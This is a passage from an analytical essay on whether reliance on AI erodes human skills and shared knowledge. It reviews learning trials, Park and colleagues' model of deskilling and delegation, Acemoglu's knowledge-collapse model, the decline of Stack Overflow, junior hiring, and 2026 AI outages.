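Randomised trials give firmer results, but they mostly test whether people learn from work that AI helps them do. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from "never-skilling", in which a novice never becomes good.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these trials, which gave nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school different kinds of help with mathematics in autumn 2023. According to the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, about fifty classes each had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised problems on it, and then they took an exam without any help. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with their books, with a chatbot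 much like ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version that had the correct solutions and gave hints instead of answers.

Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the book group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Students with the tutoring version scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as the book group in the exam. The tutoring version's safeguards therefore prevented the harm, but doing better in practice did not help the students when they worked alone.

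The ordinary chatbot, which used GPT-4, answered practice problems correctly only 51% of the time. But its mistakes do not seem to explain the lower exam scores, because students did no worse on exam questions similar to the practice problems where its reasoning was often wrong. The students' messages suggest that they mostly asked for answers and copied them. They also did not notice that they had learned less, so they had little reason to change their habits.

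Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect with an AI that had the right answers. They randomly assigned American adults to solve fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then took the AI away without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% in the control group. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and people with AI could pass that screen without being able to do fractions. A second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, screened them with an unaided test at the start instead. The gap in problems solved shrank, with 71% for people who had used AI and 77% for the control group, and the difference in skipping could have been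 due to chance.

The second experiment also compared people according to how they said they had used the AI.

| Use of AI | Share of AI group | Solved without AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or explanations | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | – | 77% | 7% |

Part of the apparent damage from asking for answers may come from differences between people that existed beforehand. People who had access to AI and ignored it did better than the control group, although neither group used AI. Those who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, and people who asked for answers may have been less so. The opening test might not have revealed this, since its problems were much easier.

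The best trial on professionals so far is smaller. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) examines how programmers learn a new library, a collection of ready-made code. Anthropic, where both authors work, describes the participants as 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew Python but not the library. Half could use an AI assistant, while the others had only documentation and web search. According to Engineer's Codex, the AI group scored about four points lower on a 27-point quiz afterwards, with the largest gap on questions about finding and fixing errors. The AI group was not significantly faster, with a median time of 19.5 minutes against 23 for the others. Anthropic reports that those who learned most while using AI had asked it for explanations or asked it conceptual questions.

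In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, participants used AI more when access cost less, and those who asked for it performed worse once it was gone. As with the fraction problems, the people who asked may have been weaker at the start.

All these trials measure performance soon after people use AI, usually within the same session, so they cannot show whether a skill someone has used for twenty years decays, or how long a poor result lasts. Records of everyday AI use cover far more people for longer, but they do not show what those people could do alone. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the "stock–formation gap" and does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

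### A model in which lost skill leads to more delegation

Park and colleagues try to fill the gap with mathematics. Their model follows a person's skill *H*, between 0 and 1, and the share *D* of tasks that the person delegates to AI. Two equations describe how these change over time:

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

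The first part of the skill equation is learning. People learn at a rate *α*, only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − *D*), and more slowly as they approach full skill (1 − *H*). They learn faster if they already have some skill, and the small number *ε*, usually 0.01, allows a person with none to start learning again. The second part is forgetting, which happens at a rate *β* and grows with the share of tasks delegated.

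In the delegation equation, *K* is the AI's capability. A person delegates more when *K* exceeds their own skill, and *γ* sets how strongly they respond to the difference. The last term is social pressure, where *D̄* is the average share that everyone delegates and *δ* is the strength of the pressure. The factor *D*(1 − *D*) makes change slow when people delegate almost nothing or almost everything.

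Park and colleagues' standard settings are *α* = 0.05 and *β* = 0.03. For someone with a skill of 0.8 who delegates half of all tasks, learning adds about 0.004 per time step and forgetting removes 0.012, so the skill falls. If the same person delegated only a fifth of the tasks, learning would add about 0.006 and forgetting would remove 0.005, so the skill would rise. Learning and forgetting balance when the person delegates about 25% of tasks. Someone with a skill of 0.95 has less left to learn, so they can delegate only about 8% of tasks without their skill falling.

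If everyone behaves alike, *D̄* equals *D*, and the delegation equation simplifies to *D*(1 − *D*)[*γ*(*K* − *H*) + *δD*]. Delegation grows when *γ*(*K* − *H*) + *δD* is positive. Suppose people's skill is 0.95, the AI's capability is 0.85, and *γ* and *δ* are equal, as in the standard settings. The condition becomes −0.10 + *D* > 0, so delegation grows once people hand over more than 10% of their tasks, even though they are still better than the AI at those tasks. Delegating more lowers their skill, which gives them another reason to delegate.

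The equations have two steady states, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and complete delegation. A tipping point lies between them. In this model, unlike in Lambiotte's, widespread use makes AI more attractive.

Park and colleagues estimate how quickly skills fade using the formula *β* = −ln(1 − loss)/time. For the Polish doctors, a 21% fall over 12 weeks gives −ln(0.79)/12, or about 0.02 a week. At that rate, a skill would halve in about 35 weeks. For pilots, they give a rate of 0.002 a month, at which a skill would take almost 29 years to halve. The harm from the same amount of delegation could therefore vary greatly between jobs.

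### What happens in the simulations

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people over 200 steps, adding random variation and repeating each case 50 times. When the AI's capability was below 0.80, people's skill stayed above 0.80. Their skill ended at 0.594 when the AI's capability was 0.85, at 0.162 when it was 0.90, and at 0.045 when it was 0.95. Park and colleagues call this an "enrichment paradox", after an ecological model in which giving prey more food can destabilise the system.

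They also tested what happens when the AI sometimes fails, or when people have to do part of their work without it. The table shows final skill when AI capability is 0.90.

| Share of time or tasks without AI | AI fails at random | Compulsory practice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.159 |
| 10% | – | 0.218 |
| 12% | 0.208 | – |
| 20% | 0.278 | 0.305 |
| 25% | 0.346 | – |
| 30% | – | 0.418 |
| 40% | – | 0.528 |

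The practice results start from a higher figure because the AI also fails 5% of the time in those simulations. Failures preserve skill only because they force people to practise, and the model leaves out the harm they cause. A hospital could get the same benefit from planned sessions without AI, when nobody has to cope with a sudden failure.

Park and colleagues correctly stress that 20% practice preserves 92% more skill than none (0.305 versus 0.159), but this is still a poor result for people who started at about 0.8. It also contradicts their claim in the introduction that this much practice preserves most of human capability. It takes 40% practice to keep skill above 0.5, the level they treat as resilient. If the model were right, one day a week without AI would slow the decline but not prevent it.

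### How well the model fits the evidence

Park and colleagues acknowledge that the collapse near 0.85 is a simulation result that nobody has observed. They say existing evidence supports the rates at which skills decay but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. In the equations without random variation, people who start with nearly full skill and delegate very little remain in that state at any capability below 1.

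The threshold probably also depends on where the simulated people start. They begin with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks, so with the standard settings their delegation grows from the first step if the AI's capability is above 0.70. If they started with a skill of 0.95 and delegated 5%, the AI's capability would have to be above 0.90. Park and colleagues checked that a threshold remains when they change five other settings, but they did not vary the starting point in those checks. One of the five, the scope of tasks that AI can do, appears in neither equation, so its effect is hard to verify.

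In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) model reasoning ability and accumulated knowledge separately and let AI strengthen or weaken them. Depending on the model's settings, people's abilities can decline smoothly, suddenly lose their healthy steady state, or rise and fall in cycles. Jolakoski and colleagues describe irreversible decline as a modelling hypothesis because existing studies have not shown that losses persist after AI is removed.

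Even the decay rates are based on doubtful readings of the underlying studies. In the Turkish study by Bastani and colleagues, students took an exam in every session, and the chatbot group scored an average of 17% lower than the book group. Park and colleagues treat this gap as a 17% loss of skill after four sessions, but the chatbot group had learned less about the topic, not forgotten what they knew. Park and colleagues also write that students with the tutoring version of the chatbot "recovered fully", but these students had not lost any skill, and Bastani and colleagues report no later test.

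They likewise describe the Polish doctors as having lost access to AI after 12 weeks, but the doctors still used it in 734 of the 1,382 later procedures. If only the AI-assisted procedures caused the decline, the rate of decline for someone who delegated everything would be about 0.037 a week, nearly twice their figure. The formula also leaves out learning, although the doctors did almost half of the later procedures without AI.

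The evidence for the other two rates is even weaker. For satellite navigation, Park and colleagues turn a correlation of −0.68 between use and spatial memory into a 30% decline over three years. A correlation measures how closely two things move together, so it cannot show how much memory anyone lost. For pilots, they treat a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of skill. If many pilots had once scored just above the pass mark, a small loss of skill could have made 38% fail.

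Park and colleagues' largest test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model uses internet use as a proxy for delegation and accounts for 94.6% of the variation in 102 scores. Much of that variation is probably lasting differences between countries, which are easier to fit than changes over time. The average score across OECD countries fell by 11 points between 2003 and 2018 and by another 17 by 2022, after the pandemic had closed schools. Changes in curriculum and population could also have contributed, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Nearly all the data come from before ChatGPT. The test also can't show whether lost skill leads people to delegate more, because the model takes internet use as an input and doesn't predict it.

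To estimate the AI's capability, they divide its scores on four tests, including medical and bar exams, by the scores of human experts. This puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023, just past the threshold, and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 two years later. The method is fragile, because a lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would reduce its 0.86 to 0.83. Exam questions also leave out much of what determines whether people delegate, such as whether the AI can access a client's files or whether the records are confidential. If AI had been more capable than most workers since 2023, the model would predict very heavy delegation by now. But early in 2026, Americans spent only about 5% of their working hours using AI, though the comparison is rough because a delegated task may take little of the worker's time.

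Park and colleagues' hardest claim to accept is that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of unaided practice to recover. Elsewhere they give recovery times of 28 to 78 steps, depending on *ε*, and in their supplement they give about 2,000 steps for getting from no skill to 0.5. With no delegation, their own equation gives ln(0.51/0.5 ÷ 0.01)/(0.05 × 1.01), or only about 92 steps. They seem to have assumed that learning continues at its slow initial pace, although in the equation it speeds up as skill returns. Ninety-two steps are less than two years if a step is a week, and less than eight years if it is a month.

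At a capability of 0.90, skill falls to 0.162. Someone at that level would get back to 0.8 in about 59 steps of doing every task unaided. People in this model could therefore relearn, but they stay unskilled mainly because they keep choosing AI. Real recovery might be slower if nobody was left to teach them, a factor the equations don't include.

### Whether people build other skills instead

Losing one skill may be worthwhile if it helps someone gain another. Few people regret that calculators have made them worse at long division, and someone who no longer drafts routine letters might have time to become a better negotiator. Bastani and colleagues accept that older tools involved the same tradeoff, but argue that ChatGPT affects a much broader range of intellectual skills and is less reliable. Their argument about breadth has grown stronger since their trial, but AI has also become more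 reliable.

Park and colleagues respond to this objection by adding a second skill to their model. If AI takes over one skill and people do nothing with the time they save, that skill collapses and the other stays as it was. If they spend all the saved time practising the other skill, their average skill level ends slightly higher than it would have been without AI. But if AI is good at both, both skills collapse however people spend their time. Park and colleagues conclude that moving to other skills delays the problem without preventing it.

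That conclusion follows partly from the model having only two skills. When AI takes over both, people in the model have nothing else to learn, whereas real people may find new kinds of work. The model also includes AI only as a replacement for practice, not as a teacher. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) suggests that this difference matters. It followed 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and identified a pattern in their practice records that it associates with AI use. The pattern went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to two elite contests. Among newer users who reached one of these contests, a larger shift towards the pattern went with better results without AI. The study is observational, and the contests select people who are already skilled, so it cannot show that AI helped them.

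Whether people have time to learn something else also depends on their employer. In the office, the higher weekly target used up the time the writers saved. A firm that had not raised the target could have used those hours for training.

Even a good exchange of skills can increase dependence. Checking AI's work is a plausible new skill for programmers, but the programmers who learned with AI did worst on questions about finding and fixing errors, which is much of what checking involves. A contract writer who becomes an excellent negotiator may be better off overall, and so may the clients, but if the AI fails for a month, the office will still need someone who can draft a contract.

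## How shared knowledge and the training of newcomers can run down

When the office's writers stop drafting contracts, they lose practice and stop making discoveries that other writers could have used. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model how the loss of these discoveries could build up over generations until even accurate AI advice is of no use to anyone.

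### Why people learn too little for each other

In the model, a good decision takes two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how courts interpret a certain clause, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as how much risk one client will accept, applies to a single case. The two are complements, so knowing the client does not help a writer who does not understand contracts.

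Working on a problem teaches a person about both the case at hand and similar cases. A writer who spends an afternoon on an awkward clause learns what this client needs and something about such clauses in general. The writer is paid for the first, while the second mostly benefits other people. Each person therefore puts in only as much effort as their own cases justify, so even before AI arrives, people learn less than would be best for everyone.

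When AI can advise on a particular case, people have much less reason to make the effort to learn. Someone who uses it to write a contract still gets a good one for the client, but nobody learns anything new about its clauses. General knowledge also goes out of date as laws change and new diseases appear, so each generation has to add to it just to maintain it.

### The equations

The model measures knowledge by its precision, meaning how closely people can estimate something. A person's knowledge of their own case has precision

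*Y* = *v* + *pe* + *τ*

where *v* is what they know without trying, *e* is their effort, *p* is how much each unit of effort teaches them about the case, and *τ* is the accuracy of the AI's advice. *X* is the precision of general knowledge, which everyone shares. *G*(*X*) is the chance of judging the general question correctly, and *G*(*Y*) is the chance of judging one's own case correctly.

In the simplest version, a decision is worth 1 if both judgements are right and nothing otherwise, and effort costs *e*^*α*/*α*. People choose the effort at which

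*e*^(*α* − 1) = *p* × *G*(*X*) × *g*(*Y*)

The left side is the cost of a little more effort, and the right side is its benefit. Here *g*(*Y*) is how much a little more precision improves the chance of judging the case correctly. The benefit grows with general knowledge and shrinks as AI becomes more accurate.

The next generation inherits a stock *X*′, given by

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *qNe*) + *Σ*²

Here *N* is the number of people who pool what they learn, *q* is how much general knowledge each unit of effort yields, and *Σ*² is how quickly the world changes.

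If *X* is zero, effort has no benefit, so nobody makes an effort and the stock stays at zero. Acemoglu and colleagues call this steady state knowledge collapse. There can also be a high-knowledge steady state, where people's discoveries exactly replace what goes out of date. As in the earlier models, a tipping point can lie between the two.

### How more accurate AI can make people worse off

The table applies these equations to an invented case in which *v* and *p* are 1, *Σ*² is 0.1, *α* is 1.2 and *qN* is 40,000. The third and last columns show the long-run outcome if society starts above the tipping point.

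| Accuracy of AI (*τ*) | Own case judged correctly | General knowledge (*X*) | Tipping point | Both judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 8.0 | 0.0001 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 4.0 | 0.008 | 74% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 1.7 | 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 83% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 52% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 0 | none | 0% |

Moderately accurate AI helps, because people gain more from the advice than they lose in general knowledge. Above an accuracy of about 0.5, further accuracy does more harm than good. At 0.9, losing half of the remaining general knowledge would be enough to start a collapse. At 1.0, general knowledge collapses whatever level it starts from.

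The harm would take a long time to show. If AI with an accuracy of 1.0 arrived in a society with a stock of 8.0, the first generation would judge both questions correctly 84% of the time, up from 68%. Results would then worsen with each generation, and the eighth would do slightly worse than people did before AI. A trial comparing people with and without AI in the first generation would find only the benefit.

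### How strongly effort must respond

A society can be drawn toward zero general knowledge only if *α* is below 1.25, which means that the elasticity of effort (how strongly effort responds to its reward) is above 4. This is a demanding condition, because even at an elasticity of exactly 4, halving the reward for each extra unit of effort would cut effort by 94%. When the elasticity is lower, AI still reduces general knowledge, but as long as some remains, it recovers to a positive level.

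The threshold of 4 also depends on general knowledge falling in proportion to effort. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if public discoveries depend mostly on deep effort, so that halving effort cuts them by three-quarters, the threshold falls to 2. Nobody has measured the elasticity in any profession. It is probably lower among doctors, who must complete years of training however good the AI is, than among people who write up solutions for strangers in their spare time.

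People discussing the paper online often left out these conditions. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object to summaries claiming that AI is mathematically certain to destroy human knowledge, or that more precise AI is always worse. The model supports neither claim. They also point out that people have worried about human thought declining since Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory, and that workers may spend the time AI saves on harder problems and share the solutions.

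They describe the model incorrectly, though, when they say its most distinctive prediction is that AI advice will deteriorate as shared knowledge shrinks. In the main model, the accuracy of the advice is fixed, so the advice stays good while people lose the ability to use it. Finding that AI advice was still improving would therefore not refute the theory.

*Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) models how AI can deteriorate. AI first displaces workers, then becomes less productive as AI-made material lowers the quality of its data, and some of the workers return. If AI stayed accurate, workers would not return for this reason, so a society could lose more of its own knowledge.

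### Whether AI can supply the missing knowledge

The main model assumes that only people discover general knowledge. That assumption looks much weaker than it did in February 2026. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a proof by OpenAI's models of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991. A proof-checking program can confirm such a result, so nobody has to trust the AI. Kallel and El Louadi raise the same objection, citing AlphaFold, the AI system that predicted protein structures.

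Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a version of their model in which AI, such as theorem-proving systems, adds a fixed amount of general knowledge to each generation's stock. The stock then cannot collapse to zero, although more accurate AI advice still lowers it. The amount AI must add to avoid serious harm depends on the model's settings, but it can be very small. In the worked example, people without AI add about 32 units per generation. At an AI accuracy of 1.0, an addition of 0.18 units from AI would leave later generations as well off as people were before AI. The first units of general knowledge are worth far more than later ones, so the worst outcome occurs only if sources other than people add almost none.

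However, mathematics is an unusually favourable case. No program can confirm which contract terms will survive in court, or whether a treatment works in frail patients, until somebody observes the results. People must also understand a discovery well enough to use it. That need can encourage effort, as the model assumes general knowledge does. According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), researchers posted simpler proofs within days after AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers.

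Knowledge from AI could also prevent a collapse while leaving people dependent on AI. If the society in the example lost its AI after its stock of knowledge had settled at the lower level, people would judge both questions correctly 55% of the time, compared with 68% before they adopted it. They would then have a reason to learn again, but rebuilding most of the stock would take about a generation.

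In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins proposes a human source of the same kind. Everyone in the model is alike and lives for one period, so the model leaves out older experts who teach and maintain standards because they care about their successors or their reputations. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in every human population studied keep working for their families after their childbearing years. AI does not remove these experts' reason to contribute, so a small number of them would rule out the zero-knowledge state. But there will be older experts to do this in fifty years only if somebody trains novices now.

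### Pooling, limits and a temporary halt

Acemoglu and colleagues find that better pooling of human knowledge always helps, because each discovery reaches more people and makes further learning more worthwhile. But the benefit grows slowly. In the worked example, pooling the discoveries of ten times as many people would raise the accuracy at which knowledge collapses from about 0.9 to 1.5.

AI can pool knowledge by summarising what millions of people have written. The main results still hold as long as this pooling does not improve too quickly as accuracy rises. A single system may also pool knowledge badly. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that replacing specialised local systems with one global system makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject.

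The second remedy is to limit the accuracy of AI advice by adding random errors to it. In the example, the best limit would be about 0.5. If general knowledge had already fallen below the tipping point for that limit, the government would first have to stop all AI advice temporarily, so that people had to learn for themselves, and then introduce the limit permanently once general knowledge had recovered. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) presents this sequence as a policy option.

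A limit on accuracy would be very hard to apply. Kallel and El Louadi note that no developer wants to make its product worse, that accuracy has many dimensions, and that governments could not easily check one another's compliance. The model also leaves out the harm a limit could do now. A patient who receives deliberately worse advice may be harmed, while the benefit goes mostly to later generations. Pooling does not require making advice worse, and a country or profession can start on its own.

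Gentler measures may keep people learning. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes research on Rogers' paradox, in which being able to copy others easily leaves a population no better off. The paradox also holds when people copy from AI, but it disappears if they work the problem out themselves whenever a copied answer fails.

### What happened to Stack Overflow

The clearest evidence that AI reduces public knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, where volunteers publicly answer programmers' questions. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports the drop using figures from the site's own database.

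| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Stack Overflow was already shrinking when ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to about 2014. Strict moderation may have driven people away. PPC Land cites research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users met obstacles such as being closed or getting no response. The archive had also grown so large that many programmers could find an existing answer. These explanations fit the 39% fall between 2016 and 2022 better than the 92% fall over the next three years.

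del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, separated the effect of ChatGPT from these older trends. They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users could not easily get ChatGPT, and with two mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Within six months, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the other sites. ChatGPT probably took some posts from those sites too, so the true effect may have been larger.

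Experienced users cut back about as much as new ones, and average votes per post hardly changed, so the lost posts were not just low-quality ones from beginners. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found instead that newer accounts were the most likely to leave. They also found no decline in Reddit's programming forums, where people have stronger social ties. This suggests that some communities can survive even when AI answers the same questions.

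Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, followed the site for three years after ChatGPT's release. By the end, question volume across 30 programming languages was about 80% below its earlier trend. Among Python questions, the share they classed as basic had dropped from 33% to 7%, while the advanced share had risen from 15% to 54%. They conclude that easy knowledge disappears first and harder knowledge persists. But the number of advanced questions may still have fallen, because the total shrank so much. If the whole site followed the Python pattern, advanced questions fell from about 200,000 in 2022 to fewer than 60,000 in 2025.

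Skilled volunteers also contributed less. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, found that in the year after ChatGPT's release, people who had mostly answered questions posted fewer answers, while people who had mostly asked questions posted more. Answers from this second group became more like ChatGPT's, and the people whose questions they answered accepted a smaller share of them.

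These studies support one step in the model, that people share less once AI can answer their questions privately, but they don't show that programmers know less. Programmers may now work through the same problems in private chats, which the AI company can learn from but the public cannot. Posting on Stack Overflow is also unpaid, so AI may affect it far more than it affects the effort people put into their jobs.

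### Weaker signs on Wikipedia

Acemoglu and colleagues describe a similar pattern on Wikipedia, with less reading and less writing on subjects that ChatGPT covers well, but the evidence on writing is weaker than their account suggests. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost readers relative to articles that did not, but its evidence that they also received fewer edits was inconclusive. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the effects on editing as muted. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) cites research that found only small recent drops in page views on some scientific topics.

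Editing could still decline later, since committed editors may carry on for years after readers leave. PPC Land reports that human traffic to Wikipedia fell by 8% in a year, even though automated crawlers pushed total visits up. With fewer readers, Wikipedia will probably have fewer future editors. Those who remain may also have more to check. English Wikipedia now has a rule for quickly deleting AI-written pages that nobody has reviewed.

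### Fewer places to start

Beginners also joined a community through easy questions, and simple tasks play the same part at work. Han and colleagues looked for an effect on pay and found that the salary premium attached to a programming language had fallen more for junior than for senior developers in 11 of 17 languages. This is weak evidence, because tossing a coin for each language would give at least 11 heads about one time in six.

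Payroll records provide stronger evidence. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. There was no such fall among experienced workers in the same occupations. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) found that junior employment declined at US firms that had advertised for people to integrate AI, mainly because they hired fewer juniors.

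The cause is disputed. The decline among young workers began soon after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised around it. Interest rates were rising at the time, and technology companies were reversing the hiring they had done during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for shocks that affect a whole firm, but not for shocks that affect junior programmers more than the firm's other staff. Firms that advertise for AI specialists may also differ from other firms in ways that affect junior hiring.

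Other studies find smaller effects. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found almost no change in earnings or hours. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, found no general rise in US unemployment in exposed occupations. They also found that young people had become about 14% less likely to start jobs in those occupations, though this result was barely statistically significant. The findings are compatible if firms mostly keep their current staff and hire fewer beginners, but they don't show how much of the slowdown in hiring AI caused.

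Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports National Student Clearinghouse figures released in October. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in a year, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Over two years, enrolment in the subject fell by 18% in undergraduate programmes and 27% in graduate programmes. Fear that AI will take jobs is a plausible reason, but the figures do not record why students chose other subjects, and graduate enrolment also depends on how many foreign students can get visas.

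Choosing another subject may be sensible for each student, but it will leave fewer graduates for employers to hire if they want more junior programmers in four years.

### Why no employer trains for the whole trade

Suppose a junior writer costs the office £40,000 a year in salary and supervision and produces work worth £30,000, so two years of training cost a net £20,000. A trained writer is worth £90,000 to the trade as a whole over a career, but the office expects to receive only £30,000 of this, because the writer may leave or ask for the higher pay that rivals would offer. After subtracting the cost of training, the office still expects to gain £10,000.

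AI then takes over the simple letters, and the junior's work is worth only £10,000 a year. Two years of training now cost £60,000. The trade would still gain £30,000 overall, but the office would lose £30,000, so it stops hiring juniors. Every other employer faces the same calculation and would rather hire writers someone else has trained.

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that workers can pay for general training themselves by accepting lower wages while they learn. In this example, the junior would have to give up half of a £30,000 salary. The remaining £15,000 a year is below the ordinary adult minimum wage in Britain, and few young people could afford the cut anyway.

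Ide (2025) models the problem across generations in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*. By working beside experts, novices pick up tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down, and later pass it on. In the model, employers automate too many entry-level tasks because they ignore what later generations would have learned. Ide roughly estimates that this could reduce long-run growth in US output per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year. AI assistants could partly make up for missed training, but they could also give juniors less reason to learn.

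A trade may need fewer experts if AI keeps doing the work well, but if it still needs as many, a shortage will be slow to appear. A trade of 1,000 writers with 40-year careers needs 25 newcomers a year to stay the same size. If it takes only ten, it still has 850 writers after a decade, and their average experience has gone up. After 25 years it has 625. To get back to 1,000 within another ten years, it would have to train more than 60 newcomers a year, with fewer experienced writers to teach them.

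## What happens when AI is taken away

People in a trade that trains too few newcomers can go years without noticing the problem, as long as their AI works. The most direct way to find out how much people depend on AI is to take it away and see what they can still do. Outages cut off access by accident, usually for a few hours. Ten heavy users in South Korea gave AI up on purpose for four days, and in 2023 programmers in Italy lost ChatGPT for four weeks. These cases show more about the effects of losing AI briefly than about the effects of losing it for months or years, when lost skills would matter most.

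### The outage of 3 September 2026

Three of the best-known AI services failed on the same Thursday morning. The table combines times from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, all in Pacific Time.

| Service | Trouble began | Service restored | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
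| Claude | Shortly after 6:25 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | Shortly after 6:25 | About 10:00 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | 8:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

*Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reported that morning that users were complaining about Google's Gemini too, but that Google had not confirmed an outage.

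Claude and Grok may well have failed for the same reason. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners", and Anthropic is one of its customers. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for that data centre, which is also in Memphis. But neither company has confirmed the connection. ChatGPT's trouble started more than an hour later, and OpenAI gave a different explanation.

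The overlap is not strong evidence of a common cause, because AI services fail often. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) lists AI outages from January 2025 to October 2026. Disruptions that affected software developers for between an hour and a day add up to 887 hours at OpenAI and 838 hours at Anthropic. Each total is about 5% of the period, though many of the disruptions were partial. If the two companies' failures were independent, they would still have coincided for roughly 46 hours.

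An analyst quoted in Kelly's *‘AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on’* (2026) took the outage as a sign of how heavily companies rely on AI. That may be right, but reports of error messages do not show how much work people lost that morning or how much of it they made up that afternoon.

### Why complaints are a weak measure

Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that major disruption days across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. The count comes from Ookla, an internet-measurement company, which used Americans' complaints on the website Downdetector. Ookla counted a major disruption day for a service whenever complaints about it exceeded ten times that service's daily median, so one date could count up to four times.

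Claude accounts for 39 of the 51 major disruption days in early 2026. Hardly anyone complained about it until mid-July 2025, when its use took off. Those quiet months make up about two-fifths of the 471 days in the data, and they probably pull Claude's median down to the level of an unusually quiet day after July, which makes the threshold easy to pass. Without Claude, the count for early 2026 is 12, compared with at most six a year earlier. ChatGPT had only two major disruption days in that quarter, although it produced four of the five largest peaks in the whole period.

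The number of complaints also depends on how many people are trying to use a service. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* notes that complaints about Copilot cluster on weekdays, when people are at work. The same fault could therefore produce more complaints on a Tuesday than on a Sunday. Ookla's figures suggest that more people now notice when AI fails, but not that it fails eight times as often.

### What stops during an outage and what carries on

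Wu used AI outages as a natural experiment on automated trading. On the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger, people run programs that profit from small price differences between exchanges. The ledger records when someone releases a new program and every trade it makes, so Wu could check whether an AI outage interrupts the writing of software, the trading, or both.

The table shows how many of 8,997 operators released a new trading program around an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic. Each operator is a blockchain address, and one person can have several.

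| Day | Operators releasing a program, compared with usual | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 67% | 49% to 92% |
| One day later | 82% | 57% to 117% |
| Two days later | 66% | 51% to 86% |
| Three days later | 123% | 90% to 169% |

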